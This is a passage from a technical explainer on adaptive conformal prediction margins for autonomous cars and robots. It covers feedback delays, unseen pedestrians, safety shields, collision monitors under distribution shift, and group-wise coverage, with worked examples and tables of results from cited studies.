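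Sharing one threshold is faster. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a version that adjusts the margin itself whenever an outcome arrives. If no error can exceed B, the step size is η and no outcome is more than d steps late, the average miss rate is within

B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T

of the target. With B = 10 metres, η = 0.1 metres and d = 30, that is 131/T. Guaranteeing an average within one point takes 13,100 steps, or 22 minutes, and the delay accounts for only 5 of those minutes.

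The average does not show how the margin behaves in the short term. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that a delay can make the correction overshoot, because several forecasts go out before the first result comes back. If a sudden change makes 30 forecasts miss in that time, their results lower a working level of 0.1 to −0.17. The margin then stays infinite for 17 seconds, until 170 successes bring the level back to 0.

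El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with how long past errors remain informative. The ratio of the two explained performance well in simulations where each error resembled the one before, but was less predictive when the errors' spread changed over time or conditions switched abruptly. A three-second delay matters little if heavy rain has made forecasts worse for the next hour, but it makes the correction useless for a pedestrian who hesitates for one second.

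### Feedback that never arrives

The car never sees some outcomes, because a pedestrian may walk behind a parked van before the three seconds are up. Suppose the car sees the outcomes of 90 out of 100 forecasts and 9 of them are misses, which is 10%. If the other ten people disappeared because they did something unexpected, those forecasts could all be misses too, and the true miss rate would be 19%.

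Wang and Simeone address one kind of missing feedback, in which the system can follow only a limited number of pending forecasts. The system chooses at random which ones to follow and gives more weight to the outcomes it sees, so an outcome it had a 25% chance of seeing counts four times. This works because the system knows the probability of seeing each outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) similarly covers the case in which the system decides which outcomes to look up. However, nobody knows the probability that a van will hide a pedestrian, and that probability may depend on what the pedestrian does.

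A pedestrian the detector never finds is a worse problem. The car makes no forecast for that person, so it records no miss and the margin does not grow. Weighting doesn't help either, because the chance of seeing the outcome is zero. If the detector finds a pedestrian late, software could go back and count the earlier frames as misses. Otherwise the correction has to come from another source, such as a second sensor or someone reviewing the recording.

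### A shield for crowded walkways

Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use adaptive margins as a "shield". A planner searches for the best route, and the shield removes any action that could lead the robot into the region around a forecast position. They simulated a robot on a grid among pedestrians whose paths came from real recordings, and set a 5% limit on the share of time the robot may spend too close to someone. They assume the robot sees every pedestrian's position.

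| Recording | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield without margins | Shield with adaptive margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 45–65 | 87.2–89.3% | 94.3–95.1% | 96.7–97.5% |
| Hotel | 35–55 | 92.1–94.4% | 95.7–96.9% | 98.2–98.8% |
| GC | 160–200 | 89.5–91.0% | 93.1–94.3% | 95.1–96.3% |

The figures are the share of time spent at a safe distance, averaged over 100 runs. Only the adaptive margins met the 95% target in every test, but share of time is a lenient measure. In the most crowded test, the average trip took 74 seconds, so a rate of 95.1% means about 3.6 seconds per trip spent too close to somebody. The average closest distance in the GC tests was 0.24 to 0.28 grid cells, about half the required 0.5, so most trips broke the distance rule at some point.

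Changes in the working level probably contributed little to the improvement. Sheng and colleagues used a step size of 0.0008 and the 30 most recent errors. With so few errors, every level between 3.2% and 6.5% gives the same margin, the largest error in the window. Starting from 5%, the level leaves that range only after more than 360 successes in a row or about two dozen misses. Most of the adaptation must therefore come from new errors entering the window. A comparison with an ordinary conformal margin from the same 30 errors would have tested this, but Sheng and colleagues compared their method only with using no margin.

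### Monitoring a car in unfamiliar conditions

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use an adaptive margin to warn of collisions. Their monitor forecasts a simulated car's path over the next five steps, computes the slack of a minimum-distance rule, and raises an alarm if the slack is smaller than the margin. They also save the cases with the largest forecast errors and retrain the forecaster on them.

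One test used a model car in a corridor, with some of its 21 lidar rays missing or noisy. The other used a racing car trained with one other vehicle on the track and tested with up to five. Each cell gives the share of violations the monitor warned of, then the share of alarms that were correct.

| Condition | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin, forecaster retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
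| Corridor, familiar | 66% / 68% | 90% / 56% | – |
| Corridor, five rays missing | 56% / 85% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Corridor, heavy noise | 90% / 79% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Track, up to five vehicles | 90% / 67% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

A margin with a shift budget could not be used because the estimated total-variation distance exceeded the permitted miss rate of 10% in every unfamiliar condition. The adaptive margin usually caught more violations than the fixed one but raised more false alarms. With five rays missing, however, it did no better than the fixed one and gave no warning of 44% of violations, although Lin and colleagues report that its coverage stayed within the theoretical bound. Both can be true because coverage counts every step equally and most steps are not close to a wall. The bound is also loose. With their step size of 0.005, it allows a miss rate above 20%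 over a 200-step run.

Retraining helped most with the missing rays, raising the share of violations caught to 94%. But it needs recordings from the new condition, including ones that end in a crash, so it cannot protect the first car to encounter that condition. The monitor also gets error-free positions for the car and all obstacles, so the tests do not show what happens when the lost rays hide an obstacle from the monitor.

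### Faster and group-wise variants

Several later methods remove the need to choose one step size. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. Dixit and colleagues used this version for the drone. The strongly adaptive method from 2023 combines several copies of the update in a similar way. *CoCoNav* (2026), a navigation method for robots in crowds, uses an approach from control engineering to respond to both the latest error and the accumulated errors. These changes shorten the delay before the margin responds, but it still responds only after a miss.

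Other methods aim for the target miss rate within groups, such as night or rain. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) introduced MVP, which keeps coverage close to the target within each named group and among steps that share the same threshold. The second condition rules out reaching 90% coverage by mixing infinite and empty sets, because the steps with infinite sets would have 100% coverage. The error within a group shrinks roughly with 1/√n, where n is the number of steps so far in that group.

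In automated driving, one important group is the set of steps on which the car proceeds. Whether it proceeds depends on the margin, but the group-wise results in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) hold only for groups that do not depend on the prediction. Abstention can therefore weaken an online guarantee, just as it weakens an ordinary one.

*ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, March 2026) uses MVP as a baseline for a four-legged robot climbing stairs. The robot predicts five points along its path, each with a region that should contain the correct point 90% of the time. One forecaster was overconfident on unfamiliar stairs, and regions calibrated in advance on ordinary demonstrations contained only 49% to 73% of the correct points. MVP raised this to between 86% and 88%.

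But MVP needed the correct points during the run, and a person would have to mark them by hand when the robot is in real use. Dong and colleagues got 84% to 92% without feedback, and with smaller regions, by training and calibrating on artificially shifted viewpoints. Their approach has no guarantee for new stairs, since it assumes that errors there resemble those on the calibration stairs. Still, for path points like these, a better forecaster was more practical than online correction.

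### Entering a region for the first time

The long-run bound holds for any data, including data from a city the car has never seen. But it doesn't justify driving there, because the average miss rate is almost no guide to how often forecasts will miss in the new city. Ten hours of driving at ten steps per second is 360,000 steps. If the car then spends ten seconds at an unfamiliar junction and every forecast there misses, the average rises by less than 0.03 percentage points.

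An engineer could restart the method at the city limits so that old successes don't count. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, the first 100 steps could then contain at most 21 misses, but 21 is too many for a planner that relies on the margins to keep clear of people.

The problem is clearer with a stricter target of 0.1% and the same γ. The first 100 steps can then contain at most one miss. After that miss, the level falls to about −0.009 and rises by only 0.00001 per step, so the margin stays infinite and the car stays in fallback for about 900 steps, or a minute and a half. Before the miss, the car drives normally. The method does nothing to make that first miss less likely, and it may injure someone.

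The car can collect calibration data in a new region without relying on its forecasts. A human driver, or a cautious controller that allows for every place a pedestrian could reach, can drive while the forecaster runs in the background and the software records its errors. If the drives are independent, the software can use these errors to compute an ordinary conformal margin before any trip depends on it. An adaptive method can then widen the margin if forecasts get worse, but should not shrink it below the conformal value.
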